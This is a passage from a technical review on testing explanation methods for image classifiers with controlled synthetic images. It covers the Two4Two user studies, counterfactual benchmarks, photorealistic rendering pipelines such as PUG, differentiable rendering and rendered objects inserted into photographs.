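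$R^2$ separates shape from bending because it depends on the direction of the change. Suppose an attribute rises by 1 in two image pairs and falls by 1 in two others. If the logit changes by +2, +2, −2 and −2, then $R^2$ is 1. If it changes by +2, −2, +2 and −2, then $R^2$ is 0, although the median size of the change is 2 in both cases. Bending behaves like the second example, while shape has a moderately consistent effect. Nobody could have predicted shape's effect from the dataset's design alone, because shape did not help the network classify the ambiguous animals.

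The network's internal features show the same pattern. The logit is $f = w^T z + b$, where $z$ is a vector of features and $w$ a vector of learned weights. If an intervention changes the features by $\Delta z$, at an angle $\theta$ to $w$, the logit changes by $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert \Delta z\rVert \cos\theta$. Rotating the animal changed the features more than recolouring it did (the average length of $\Delta z$ was 68.5 against 53.8), but the change from rotation was almost perpendicular to $w$, at 89.8° on average, compared with 85.3° for recolouring. The features therefore contain plenty of information about rotation that barely affects the output.

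$R^2$ doesn't measure the size of an effect, so an attribute with a tiny but perfectly regular influence would score 1. It also misses effects that reverse from one image to the next. If the network responded to the contrast between the animal and the background, a bluer background might raise the logit for red animals and lower it for blue ones. The background would affect the logit in every image and still have an $R^2$ near zero. A value of 0.006 therefore rules out a consistent effect in one direction, but the network could still be using the background in other ways.

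### What people found with each explanation

Sixt and colleagues wanted to know whether an explanation helps people more than simply looking at the network's outputs. Their baseline was a grid of 50 images in five columns, sorted by logit from "very certain" of one class to "very certain" of the other. In 2021, Schuessler and colleagues had shown a longer grid to 30 people, with colour and rotation as the planted biases. While 83% recognised that leg position mattered, only 43% found the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. In a first preregistered study for the 2022 paper, 86% of the 43 usable participants recognised the legs and 49% found the colour bias, so a better technique could still improve on the grid.

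The main study, also preregistered, compared the grid with two explanation methods. For the counterfactuals, Sixt and colleagues had built the classifier as an *invertible* network, one whose computation can run backwards from features to image. If $\varphi$ is the forward computation, so that $z = \varphi(x)$, they moved the features along the weight vector and inverted the result:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad f(\tilde{x}) = f(x) + \alpha\, w^T w .$$

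The step size $\alpha$ sets the new logit exactly. Each row of the counterfactual grid showed one animal gradually changing as its classification went from high-confidence Peeky to high-confidence Stretchy.

The concept-based explanation split the activations of a middle layer into ten components and kept the five that correlated best with the logit. Participants saw example images for each component, with the matching regions highlighted.

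The researchers recruited people with academic degrees online, trained them with three videos and comprehension tests, and randomly assigned each person to one of the three techniques. Participants marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network. The correct answers were "relevant" for legs, colour and shape, and "irrelevant" for background and posture. The analysis included 192 of the 240 completed responses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

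| Technique | Participants | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Sorted grid | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not statistically significant (P = 0.441). It was also smaller than the difference between this grid group and the participants in the first study, who had seen the same kind of grid and scored 73.4%.

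Excluding participants may have slightly raised the average for counterfactuals. If a technique confuses people, removing the most confused raises its average. Two annotators read the written justifications and removed participants who had pasted the same answer everywhere or had badly misunderstood the task. They removed 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group and 21 in the concept group, but only 9 in the grid group.

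Counterfactuals were better for the legs and colour, and the grid was better for the background. All three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, though Sixt and colleagues had not preregistered the comparisons by attribute. The written answers suggest that colour was hard to find in the grid because many participants expected a relevant attribute to follow a rule without exceptions. When they saw blue animals of both kinds, they concluded that colour didn't matter. A row of counterfactuals has no such exceptions, because it shows the same animal changing colour as the output changes.

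The concept group scored below chance on every attribute. Colour, shape and posture share the same pixels, so highlighting the animal doesn't show which of them is relevant, and participants often expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and in every image. But the study tested a weak version of the method. The network's activations include negative values, which the original procedure does not allow, so the researchers had to adapt it. Even the five best components correlated with the logit at only 0.21 to 0.34. The poor score may be due as much to that adaptation as to the general limits of concept-based explanations.

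### A slight change in the background

The background result puzzled Sixt and colleagues, because an explanation that shows the relevant attributes should make irrelevant ones easier to dismiss. They reread the written answers of the counterfactual group and found that 29 participants had noticed no change in the background and called the background irrelevant. Of the 21 who had noticed a change, 9 thought it too slight to matter and 12 decided that the background was relevant.

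To check whether the change was really there, the researchers trained a second network, MobileNetV2, to read the attribute values from an image. They call it an observer. They trained it on a version of Two4Two without any biases, so it could not use one attribute as a stand-in for another. They then ran it on every step of the counterfactual rows and took the difference between the highest and lowest reading in each row:

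| Attribute | Average change along a row |
|---|---|
| Leg position | 0.662 |
| Block shape | 0.624 |
| Animal colour | 0.440 |
| Background colour | 0.045 |

The background changed by about 5% of its range. The observer's typical error for background colour was about 0.01 on ordinary renderings, so noise probably doesn't account for all of the change. It might account for some, because the difference between the highest and lowest readings can never be negative, and because the observer was not trained on images made by an invertible network.

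So the 12 participants had seen correctly. Whether their answer was wrong is debatable, since changing the background flips 2.64% of predictions. The answer key had only "relevant" and "irrelevant", and participants could not judge from the counterfactuals how much visible change was enough to count as relevant.

The observer's readings also show that the amount of visible change is a poor guide to importance. Shape changed almost as much as the legs and more than colour, though the interventions had shown that colour affects the network more than shape does. As a Peeky turns into a Stretchy, its legs move outwards, its blocks become rounder and its colour shifts towards red all at once, although Sixt and colleagues had expected the rows to highlight features in isolation. A viewer can therefore see which attributes might be responsible but can't tell how much each one contributes.

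### Counterfactual explainers on data with known attributes

Later researchers checked counterfactuals for unwanted changes without asking people. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) counts how many attributes change unintentionally in CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 labels each. This count can only include labelled attributes. Velazquez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, object that CelebA's labels do not fully describe the images and that some, such as "Attractive", are subjective. They compared explainers on synthetic images whose attributes describe them completely. *LeapFactual* (2025) checks how much the shape measurements of handwritten digits change when a counterfactual turns one digit into another.

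*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed of these tests. Its synthetic dataset, Square, has four attributes: the brightness of a square, its horizontal and vertical position, and the brightness of the background. The square's brightness determines the class, but the background's brightness correlates with it. The classifier learns to use the background, and a good counterfactual should reveal this.

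The researchers compared four explainers: ACE, DiME, FastDiME and SCE. All four change the image step by step in the direction that lowers the classifier's logit, and use a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise) to keep the result plausible. SCE, their own method, follows the gradient of a smoother copy of the classifier and prevents the second counterfactual from repeating the change made in the first, so that a user can see the square and the background change separately.

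A counterfactual can flip a classifier's output without showing anything useful, because classifiers also respond to faint patterns that people don't notice. Bender and colleagues therefore checked whether each successful counterfactual also flipped the output of a second network trained to imitate the first. On Square, DiME flipped the first network's output for 31.9% of the images, but only 28.4% of those counterfactuals also flipped the second network's output. SCE flipped the first network's output for 100% of the images, and 96.1% of those counterfactuals also flipped the second's.

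Their final measure, *gain*, replaces the human participant with a program that knows the right answer. The program inspects each counterfactual. If only the misleading attribute has changed, the image goes into the training set with its original label, and the classifier trains again. Gain is the share of the classifier's errors that this removes:

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error before}} .$$

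If the classifier was wrong on 40% of a balanced test set before and on 10% afterwards, the gain is 75%.

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on Square with four random seeds and added their new method, DiDAE. It edits one direction at a time in a pretrained network's features, then generates the matching image.

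| Explainer | Gain on Square, 2025 | Gain on Square, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SCE | 93.4% | 90.6% |
| DiDAE | not tested | 77.0% |
| DiME | 9.3% | 69.1% |
| FastDiME | −3.3% | 66.3% |
| ACE | 0.0% | 38.8% |

SCE stayed first, but DiME and FastDiME went from nearly useless to fairly good. The two papers' protocols differ somewhat, and ACE's standard deviation across seeds in 2026 was as large as its average, so a benchmark's results can be unstable even when every attribute of its images is known.

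The ranking also changed on photographs. In a test of recognising blond hair in CelebA, with a planted correlation between hair colour and sex, DiDAE's gain was 35.5% and SCE's was 23.4%, the latter from a single seed. Bender and colleagues (2026) suggest that Square suits SCE because the square and the background occupy separate regions, whereas the relevant attributes of a face are spread over the whole image. Two4Two was designed to include this difficulty, which depends on how attributes overlap, not on how realistic the images look. DiDAE also had an advantage because the researchers had aligned its directions with CelebA's attribute labels, which SCE doesn't use.

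A compromise is to plant one known attribute in real images. In their 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues added a small copyright-style tag to the corner of CelebA photographs so that it correlated with smiling. SCE's gain was 69.6% for one classifier but only 30.9% for another, a vision transformer. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) put a black dot at the centre of 90% of the chest X-rays that showed disease. The rest of each image is real, but the experimenter controls only the tag or the dot.

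Twelve of Sixt and colleagues' participants mistook a faint background change for an important one, an error that a program given the right answer will not make. The 2026 paper by Bender and colleagues lists a blinded study with people as future work, because most of the automatic measures cannot distinguish a meaningful edit from a meaningless pattern that happens to change several networks' predictions. They report that SCE's edits to faces often consisted of masks and textures that no longer looked like a face but still scored well.

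### Prior knowledge and the cost of realism

In tests with people, participants shouldn't be able to guess from the images alone what a classifier relies on. Photographs pasted together, as in BAM, make viewers suspect the background. Ordinary photographs let participants draw on what they already know. Schuessler and colleagues cite an earlier user study in which some participants began to reason about specific horse-riding equipment. Someone who knows about riding may guess that a classifier uses the saddle to recognise a horse, even without an explanation. If the guess is right, it counts in the explanation's favour. Medical images make the problem worse, because only experts can judge them and experts are hard to recruit.

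Two4Two can't test whether people reject correct explanations that contradict their expectations, as with the cross on the X-rays. People who use explanations in practice have such expectations, but nobody has prior knowledge of Peekies and Stretchies. Participants learned to tell them apart in a few minutes, and no attribute seemed a more natural clue than another.

A photorealistic version of Two4Two would let researchers test networks trained on ordinary photographs, which can't be expected to work well on coloured blocks. Its results might also resemble what users experience in practice, though a single realistic dataset would probably not be enough to judge a method. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin et al., 2022) tested attribution methods with 1,150 people in three real-world scenarios and found that how much a method helped varied widely between scenarios.

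Making the images photorealistic would have considerable drawbacks. Sixt and colleagues needed more than ten pilot studies to refine the original design, and they spent about £5,000 on those, the two main studies and software. How noticeable a bias is depends on everything else in the image, so changing the style would mean adjusting the bias again. It would also be harder to change one attribute alone, since repainting a car also changes its reflection in a wet road. An observer network would have to measure many more attributes, and any that the designers forgot could change unmeasured in a counterfactual. The invertible classifier would probably have to be larger too, since it already had 261 million parameters for images of eight blocks on a plain background.

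Some of the loss may be avoidable. Participants' prior knowledge is about the object rather than the picture's style, so an invented animal rendered convincingly into a real photograph could look realistic and still be new to everyone. Augmented reality would suit this design, but in the work that Sixt and colleagues cite for the idea, the inserted objects were cars, which every participant already has expectations about.

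## Rendering a complete photorealistic scene

CLEVR-XAI, FunnyBirds and Two4Two consist of rendered images that don't look like photographs. A photorealistic rendering needs detailed 3D models, convincing materials and surroundings, and a program that computes light accurately. The experimenter has to achieve this realism without losing control of any attribute.

### From a scene description to a picture

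A scene is built from *assets*, which are 3D models with materials that set how each surface reflects light. A *scene description* specifies one picture by listing its assets, their positions, sizes and rotations, the lamps and the camera. A *sampler* chooses these entries, called attributes, at random within limits set by the experimenter, who can introduce a bias at this point. The renderer then computes the light that reaches the camera, and a last step can add camera effects such as blur or grain.

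*Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a pipeline, built in Blender, for images of laboratory plates. A script creates six wells and scatters plaques over them, randomises the lighting and camera from a recorded seed, and applies effects after rendering. It also exports one mask for the wells and one for the plaques.

Such masks take almost no extra computation, because the renderer has to work out which surface each pixel shows anyway. The same calculation gives the distance to that surface and the direction it faces, and the scene description already contains the exact attribute values. Shadows can have masks too, although CLEVR-XAI's masks left them out. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026) marks every visible point where a chosen object blocks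 the lamp.

Glass complicates this because a pixel that shows a chair through a window belongs to both the chair and the window. *RenderFlow* (2026), which presents a neural network that imitates a renderer, keeps these outputs unambiguous by manually removing transparent materials from its scenes. This makes the scenes easier to label but less like real rooms.

### The rendering equation

Renderers that aim at physical accuracy solve the *rendering equation*. It gives the light $L_o$ that leaves a surface point $p$ in the direction $\omega_o$, for example towards the camera:

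$$L_o(p,\omega_o) = L_e(p,\omega_o) + \int_{\Omega} f_r(p,\omega_i,\omega_o)\,L_i(p,\omega_i)\,(\omega_i\cdot n)\,d\omega_i .$$

$L_e$ is the light that the surface emits itself, which is zero unless the surface is a lamp or a screen. The integral adds up the light $L_i$ arriving from every direction $\omega_i$ in the hemisphere $\Omega$ above the surface. The material determines $f_r$, the proportion of this light that the surface reflects towards $\omega_o$ (unrelated to the logit $f$). The last factor, the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the surface normal $n$, accounts for slanting light spreading over a larger area.

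The incoming light $L_i$ is hard to compute. It arrives from other points, so computing it means solving the same equation at those points, and so on through the scene. For the same reason, repainting one object can tint the wall beside it.

*Path tracing* estimates the integral by random sampling. From each visible point the program picks a random direction, follows it to the next surface, picks again, and continues until it reaches a light or a maximum number of bounces. It then averages $N$ such paths per pixel:

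$$\hat{L}_o = L_e + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{f_r(p,\omega_k,\omega_o)\,L_i(p,\omega_k)\,(\omega_k\cdot n)}{q(\omega_k)},$$

where $q(\omega_k)$ is the probability density of picking direction $\omega_k$. The error appears as grain and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the grain takes four times as many paths. Esfahani and colleagues used 150 paths per pixel and a maximum depth of 8. The *RenderFlow* researchers used 256 samples and then removed the remaining grain with denoising software.

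Game engines have to draw many pictures per second, so they usually *rasterise*: they project each triangle onto the screen and colour it with a short formula. They approximate shadows, reflections and light that has bounced more than once. The images have little grain but contain systematic errors. For example, a mirror may not show an object outside the camera's view, and more computing time won't fix that. Blender includes both kinds of renderer. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026), a project that renders spacecraft above the Earth, used the ray-traced one, Cycles, because its lighting was substantially more realistic than that of the rasterised one, EEVEE, although rendering took significantly longer.

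### Rendering the same scene twice

To make paired images, the experimenter stores the finished scene description, changes one entry and renders again. Storing only the sampler's random seed is riskier because, if the sampler draws the attributes one after another, adding a lamp can shift every later draw and change much more of the picture than the lamp. Fixing the path tracer's own seed keeps the grain similar in both pictures. Esfahani and colleagues also keep the raw images for their benchmark and use the denoised ones only for display.

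The rendering equation is linear in the emitted light, so a picture of a scene lit by two lamps is the sum of the pictures lit by each lamp alone. *LightLab* (2025), which describes a tool for changing the lights in photographs, rendered each Blender scene once per lamp with all the others off. An experimenter can add such pictures in any proportion to get every combination of lamp brightness without rendering again. The sum is only correct before the program compresses the brightness range for display, so *LightLab* stored the uncompressed values.

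Esfahani and colleagues used pairs most thoroughly. They rendered 500 families of simple rooms, each with one physically correct picture and ten in which one relation is wrong, for instance because an object has no shadow, floats above the floor or is missing from a mirror. They made some of these errors by editing the scene and others by combining several renders. They then fine-tuned vision-language models to name the error. These models take a picture and a text as input and answer in text. The table shows the F1 scores for one of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over the eleven possible answers.

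| Test pictures | Score |
|---|---|
| New scenes, errors made as in training | 64.0% |
| New shapes, materials and lighting | 52.4% |
| Familiar appearance, errors made by a different procedure | 40.8% |

One could make a shadow point the wrong way by moving the lamp or by pasting in a shadow from another render. The physical error is the same, so much of the 23-point drop must come from traces of the procedure, such as a faint edge around the pasted shadow. Some of the labels are hard to tell apart anyway, and people scored 82.0% on the first kind of picture.

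The study did not test explanation methods, but the shortcut would distort such a test. A network might detect a missing shadow from slight smoothing of the floor where the shadow was. The mask for a missing shadow covers exactly that area, so an attribution map that marks the smoothing would get a high score, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network has learned how shadows work. Esfahani and colleagues also distinguish the pixels that an intervention changes from the pixels that contain the evidence. With a floating object, part of the evidence is the gap beneath it, which their mask may not include.

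### Scenes written by programs, and what they cost

Because artists can build only a limited number of rooms, some scenes are made with a *procedural generator*, a program that builds the geometry from rules and random numbers. *A Scalable Pipeline Combining Procedural 3D Graphics and Guided Diffusion* (2025) uses a procedural model of a mushroom to fill a bed with rows of mushrooms at different stages of growth. The pipeline automatically records the depth and mask of each mushroom.

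Arranging a scene takes time before rendering starts. *Sceniris* (2025) reports that Infinigen, an existing generator, takes up to ten minutes to arrange one living room, and that another tool takes about ten seconds for a tabletop. *Sceniris* aims to arrange 100 to 1,000 scenes per second, which would leave rendering as the slowest step.

Render times vary even more than arrangement times. The shortest in the table below comes from *PUG* (2023), a family of datasets made with the commercial game engine Unreal Engine. The longest comes from *SimpleProc* (2026), which generates scenes for training networks to reconstruct 3D shape from several views.

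| Source | Renderer and scenes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| *PUG* | Unreal Engine, 512 × 512 pixels | about 1 s |
| Esfahani and colleagues | Mitsuba 3, simple rooms, 500 × 500 pixels | about 6.5 s |
| *RenderFlow* | Unreal Engine 5, procedural scenes, 512 × 512 pixels | about 9 s |
| *RenderFlow* | Unreal Engine 5, artist-made scenes, 512 × 512 pixels | often over 36 s |
| *SimpleProc* | procedural scenes | 262 s |

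The figures for Esfahani and colleagues and for *RenderFlow* are averages over whole batches, and the hardware differs, so only the large gaps are meaningful. Game engines aren't always fast. In *RenderFlow*, Unreal with 256 samples per pixel took longer than the research renderer Mitsuba did on its plain rooms.

Paired images suit this method because the experimenter arranges each scene once and then only has to render its variants. Testing nine attributes in 1,000 scenes takes 10,000 images, because each scene needs an original and nine changed versions. One graphics card would render them in under three hours at *PUG*'s speed, or in about 30 days at *SimpleProc*'s, which would also need 490 seconds of processor time to generate each scene. Either is feasible for a laboratory, but the difference would matter in a study that needs several rounds of piloting, as Two4Two did.

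### PUG: photorealistic scenes driven from Python

The FAIR team at Meta built PUG (Photorealistic Unreal Graphics) to study how networks represent images and how robust they are, because the controlled datasets then in use didn't look enough like photographs. The team bought or downloaded 3D models, imported them into Unreal's editor and compiled each environment into a program that runs on an ordinary computing cluster. A researcher lists the attributes in a configuration file, sends them from Python to the running program over a network connection, freezes the scene and receives an image. The team rendered about 200,000 images in roughly an hour on 64 graphics cards.

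*PUG: Animals* contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 surface textures and 4 camera directions, or 215,040 images. Since each animal is always the same 3D model, a network that recognises the elephant on a road but not in a museum must have failed because of the surroundings. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds reached 80% accuracy on the other 14. With only 30 training backgrounds, accuracy on the rest was much lower. Showing some of the animals in front of every background made the results worse, but doing the same with textures improved them.

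The team also measured how changing one attribute of a picture moved the vector that each of nine vision-language models computes for it. They compared the direction of this movement between animals using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average was 0.78 for a change of background, 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size. The team did not test concept-based explanations, but these results matter for methods such as TCAV, which uses one direction per concept. In these models, a direction for "restaurant background" learned from penguins would probably work for cats, but a direction for "large" probably would not.

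*PUG: ImageNet* is a test set for classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. It has 88,328 images of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes, and varies one attribute at a time: background, size, texture, light intensity, or the orientation of the camera or the object. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of the eleven tested models, averaged over all values of each attribute. The rotation column is for turning the object about its vertical axis.

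| Model | ImageNet photographs | Rotation | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.4 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

The team found no significant relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the rendered images. Even the best figure for the rendered images is far below the same model's accuracy on photographs. The averages reflect both the attribute and the unfamiliar look of the objects, so they can't show how much an attribute alone lowers accuracy. The low scores would also be a problem when testing explanations, because there is little point in asking which part of a rendered kettle the classifier relied on if it doesn't recognise the kettle.

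*PUG: SPAR* uses 43,560 images to test vision-language models on scenes of increasing difficulty: an empty background, one animal, two animals, and two animals with different textures. Most models recognised the ten backgrounds, but they did much worse with two animals than with one. Ten models scored between 47% and 56% when choosing between a correct caption and one with left and right swapped, where guessing gives 50%. A fourth dataset, *PUG: AR4T*, has about 250,000 captioned images for training. Fine-tuning the model CLIP on it raised the average score on an existing test of relations and word order from 57.3% to 65.4%, but performance on the left-right task in *PUG: SPAR* stayed at chance. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

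The datasets would also be useful for testing explanations. *PUG: Animals* contains 3,360 groups of 64 pictures that differ only in the background, which gives more than six million pairs. An experimenter could build a biased training set without rendering anything, for example by choosing pictures in which most elephants stand on roads. The released images have no masks, which the team lists as future work, so an experimenter can't directly check whether an attribution map falls on the animal. In the two-animal pictures with textures, the blue or grass-covered animal is always on the left, so an experimenter also can't show that a network uses texture rather than position.

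No published study appears to have used PUG to test an explanation method. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) used *PUG: Animals* and found that models generally did better on the full set of attribute combinations when their internal vectors were closer to a sum of one vector per attribute. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) introduced a similar dataset with 12 animals and 8 colours to test whether CLIP connects each colour with the right animal. Both papers study representations, which concept-based explanations depend on, but neither tests an explanation method.

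### The gradient of an attribute

Rendering a pair measures the effect of one particular change. A *differentiable renderer* also computes how fast each pixel $x_p$ changes as an attribute $\theta_j$ changes. Combined with the classifier's ordinary gradient, this gives the rate at which the logit changes with the attribute:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_j} = \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\,\frac{\partial x_p}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

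If turning a bus by one degree brightens three pixels by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the logit's gradients at those pixels are 2, −1 and 0.5, the logit rises by 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 per degree. The derivative is harder to compute at the outline of the bus, where a pixel switches abruptly from bus to background and an ordinary derivative misses the change. Redner, a differentiable ray tracer, takes extra samples along such edges.

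Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, used Redner to find small changes to a scene that make a classifier fail. The simplest of their three methods moves every attribute by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the logit of the correct class, then renders again:

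$$\theta^{(k+1)} = \theta^{(k)} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\Big|_{\theta^{(k)}}\right).$$

They retrained the last layer of the classifier VGG-16 on rendered objects from twelve classes, then changed each object's pose and slightly altered its shape. After five steps, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 52.9%, and their strongest method lowered it to 48.5%. Thirty people recognised the objects in the altered pictures 98% of the time and gave the changes an average realism rating of 6.35 out of 10.

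Plain sampling lowered accuracy more, to 27.4%, when Jain and colleagues tried five evenly spaced rotations of up to 43° in each direction and kept the most harmful one. They argue that gradients are more efficient because each one yields a useful image without five attempts, but their own methods also ran for five steps, each with a new render. The gradient may not be worth computing when there are only one or two attributes to search, but it should help more when there are dozens.

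Their aim was robustness, but each altered scene is close to a counterfactual explanation, with the change given in measurable units. For example, the classifier no longer labels a particular bus as a bus when it is turned by a given number of degrees. Unlike the counterfactuals in the Two4Two study, an altered scene can't include an unplanned change of background, because the method changes only the attributes the researchers selected. The gradient alone is a weaker guide to importance, because it describes tiny changes around one scene and doesn't exist for attributes with no intermediate values, such as whether a beak is present.

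In another experiment, they altered street scenes to fool a car detector, using software that separates an image into objects and re-renders it. The detector's average precision was 99.4% on the unaltered scenes. It stayed between 98.2% and 99.7% when they changed only one attribute (colour, weather, foliage, position, rotation or shape), but fell to 65.9% when they changed position, rotation and shape together. Someone who tested only one attribute at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

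The measured effect of an attribute also depends on how far the experimenter varies it. Changing the lighting didn't affect accuracy in the Redner experiments, but it reduced accuracy more than any other attribute in *PUG: ImageNet*. The classifiers and scenes differ, but so do the limits on each change, which Jain and colleagues tuned by eye to keep the pictures realistic. A ground truth that ranks light above or below pose therefore holds only for a stated range of each.

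### Rendered kitchens for concept-based explanations

PseudoKitchens, introduced in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), seems to be the closest thing to a photorealistic rendered dataset for testing explanations. It contains images of rendered kitchens, with exact labels for every concept and its location in the picture. Hill and colleagues used it to evaluate classifiers that predict named concepts and then compute the class from those concepts, which serve as the explanation.

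Their method looks for finer concepts within those a model has already learned. For example, a model that has learned "contains vegetables" may also represent onions and carrots separately, even without labels for them. To find these finer concepts, they train a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites the model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, and treat each feature as a possible sub-concept. They then compare the features with labels held back during training, measuring the probability that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

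On PseudoKitchens, the average was 0.88, compared with 0.75 for a model of the same design without the discovered concepts. It was 0.93 on two simple synthetic datasets, and 0.85 and 0.88 on photographs of birds and other animals. These averages include only features that matched at least one held-back label with a score above 0.7, so they measure how good the successful discoveries were, but not how often the method found something meaningless.

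The labels also record what is in the kitchen, which may differ from what the classifier used. Hill and colleagues partly address this by correcting the model's sub-concepts by hand. The model then classified more kitchens correctly, so the sub-concepts influence its output. A more direct test would be to render the same kitchen without the onions, but their evaluation relies on the labels and on changes inside the model. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) still describes a gap in evaluating sparse autoencoders against a ground truth on complex images.

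### Too few models, and scenes too tidy

A classifier of real photographs may distinguish a thousand classes, but good 3D models exist for only some of them. *PUG: ImageNet* covers 151 of ImageNet's thousand classes, with fewer than five objects per class on average, and the team concedes that its free models vary significantly in quality. Jain and colleagues had 5,421 training images of cars but only 53 of mailboxes, because the public collection they used had so few mailboxes. An explanation method may therefore be tested most reliably on cars and animals, which artists like to model, and hardly at all on objects that nobody has modelled well.

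Reusing the same few 3D models creates a different problem when a network trains on the renders. *PUG: Animals* has one model per animal, so a network can learn the exact pattern of one elephant's skin instead of what elephants have in common. Rendering that elephant in front of 64 backgrounds doesn't change the elephant itself. A map that marks a small patch of skin might then be correct, but it would reveal little about how the method performs on a classifier that has to recognise elephants in general. Procedural models avoid the repetition for mushrooms, because a short program can vary their shape convincingly, but most animals and household objects are much harder to describe by rules.

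Rendered scenes also tend to be tidier than real ones. The PUG team describes the pictures in *PUG: Animals* as very clean, with every animal easy to identify. In a photograph of a farmyard, half the cow may be behind a gate, with a second cow and a tractor in the background, and this clutter makes it hard to tell which evidence a classifier used. Designers can add clutter on purpose, as in the procedural bed, where the mushrooms grow in natural clusters and hide much of one another. But with every added object, there are more attributes to record and more ways for one change to affect the rest of the picture.

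## Inserting rendered objects into real photographs

Augmented-reality insertion renders only the object under study and places it in a real photograph. A photograph of a street already contains the clutter that designers of fully rendered scenes have to build, such as parked bicycles, wet leaves and a second car half hidden behind a van, so an experimenter studying cars needs good 3D models only of the cars to be inserted.

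In this section, "augmented reality" means inserting rendered objects into real photographs to make still test images. The term usually suggests a headset that draws virtual things over the wearer's view, as in *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues, 2026), which uses augmented reality to display an explanation. The headset runs an object detector on what the wearer sees and draws the detector's heatmap onto the real objects. Someone looking for a can of beans in the fridge might see part of the heatmap fall on a can of pet food, because the detector confuses the two.

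### Matching the camera and finding a surface

The renderer's virtual camera has to match the real one in position, direction and focal length. If $F$ is the focal length measured in pixels, an object of height $H$ at distance $d$ appears

$$h = \frac{F\,H}{d}$$

pixels tall. With $F = 1{,}000$, a car 1.5 metres tall appears 150 pixels tall at 10 metres and 75 pixels tall at 20. An experimenter who wrongly assumed $F = 1{,}200$ would draw every inserted car a fifth too large beside the real ones.

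Experimenters who take their own photographs can measure the camera's position. Kluge and Staadt (2024), in *Assessing Photorealism of Rendered Objects in Real-World Images*, photographed a checkerboard and calculated the camera's position from where the board's corners appeared in the picture. For someone else's photograph, Karsch (2015), in *Inverse Rendering Techniques for Physically Grounded Image Editing*, uses vanishing points, where parallel edges of a room seem to meet. The vanishing points of three perpendicular directions give the camera's focal length and orientation.

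The object also has to rest on a surface. Specifying the position and rotation of an object floating in space takes six numbers, but a car on a flat road takes only three, two for its position and one for the direction it faces. Abu Alhaija and colleagues knew the height and angle of the camera on their recording car, so they could work out where the road was. Karsch models a room as a box and lets the user correct its corners and add tables.

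*AR as an Evaluation Playground* (Ganj, Zhao and Guo, 2025) presents ARCADE, a tool that looks for flat surfaces in a recorded scene, picks random positions on them and discards any that fall outside the picture. ARCADE tests networks that estimate depth or lighting by showing how their errors affect an inserted object. In one scene, a virtual panel had to stand 0.75 metres away to hide the right parts when the depth data came from a phone, but 1.3 metres away when it came from two neural networks' estimates.

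Of those two networks, Depth Anything V2 had about 25% less error than ZoeDepth on a standard benchmark, but it still misplaced objects in many scenes, and some teapots appeared to float above the table. Anyone building a test set would therefore do better to measure distances than to estimate them with a network, though sensors can also be wrong. When Ganj and colleagues opened the curtains in a room, their depth camera's readings changed so much that a network's apparent relative error rose by 40%.

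### Recording the light

An *environment map* is a panorama of the light that reaches one point from every direction. It supplies the incoming light $L_i$ in the rendering equation. The classic way to record one is to photograph a mirror ball at the spot where the object will stand.

In a single photograph of the ball, a lamp and a white wall may both come out pure white, although the lamp is thousands of times brighter. An object lit from that photograph would get too little direct light and cast too weak a shadow. Kluge and Staadt therefore took pictures at exposure values from −2 to 20 in steps of 2 and merged them. Each unit is a factor of two, so the twelve settings cover a range of about four million to one.

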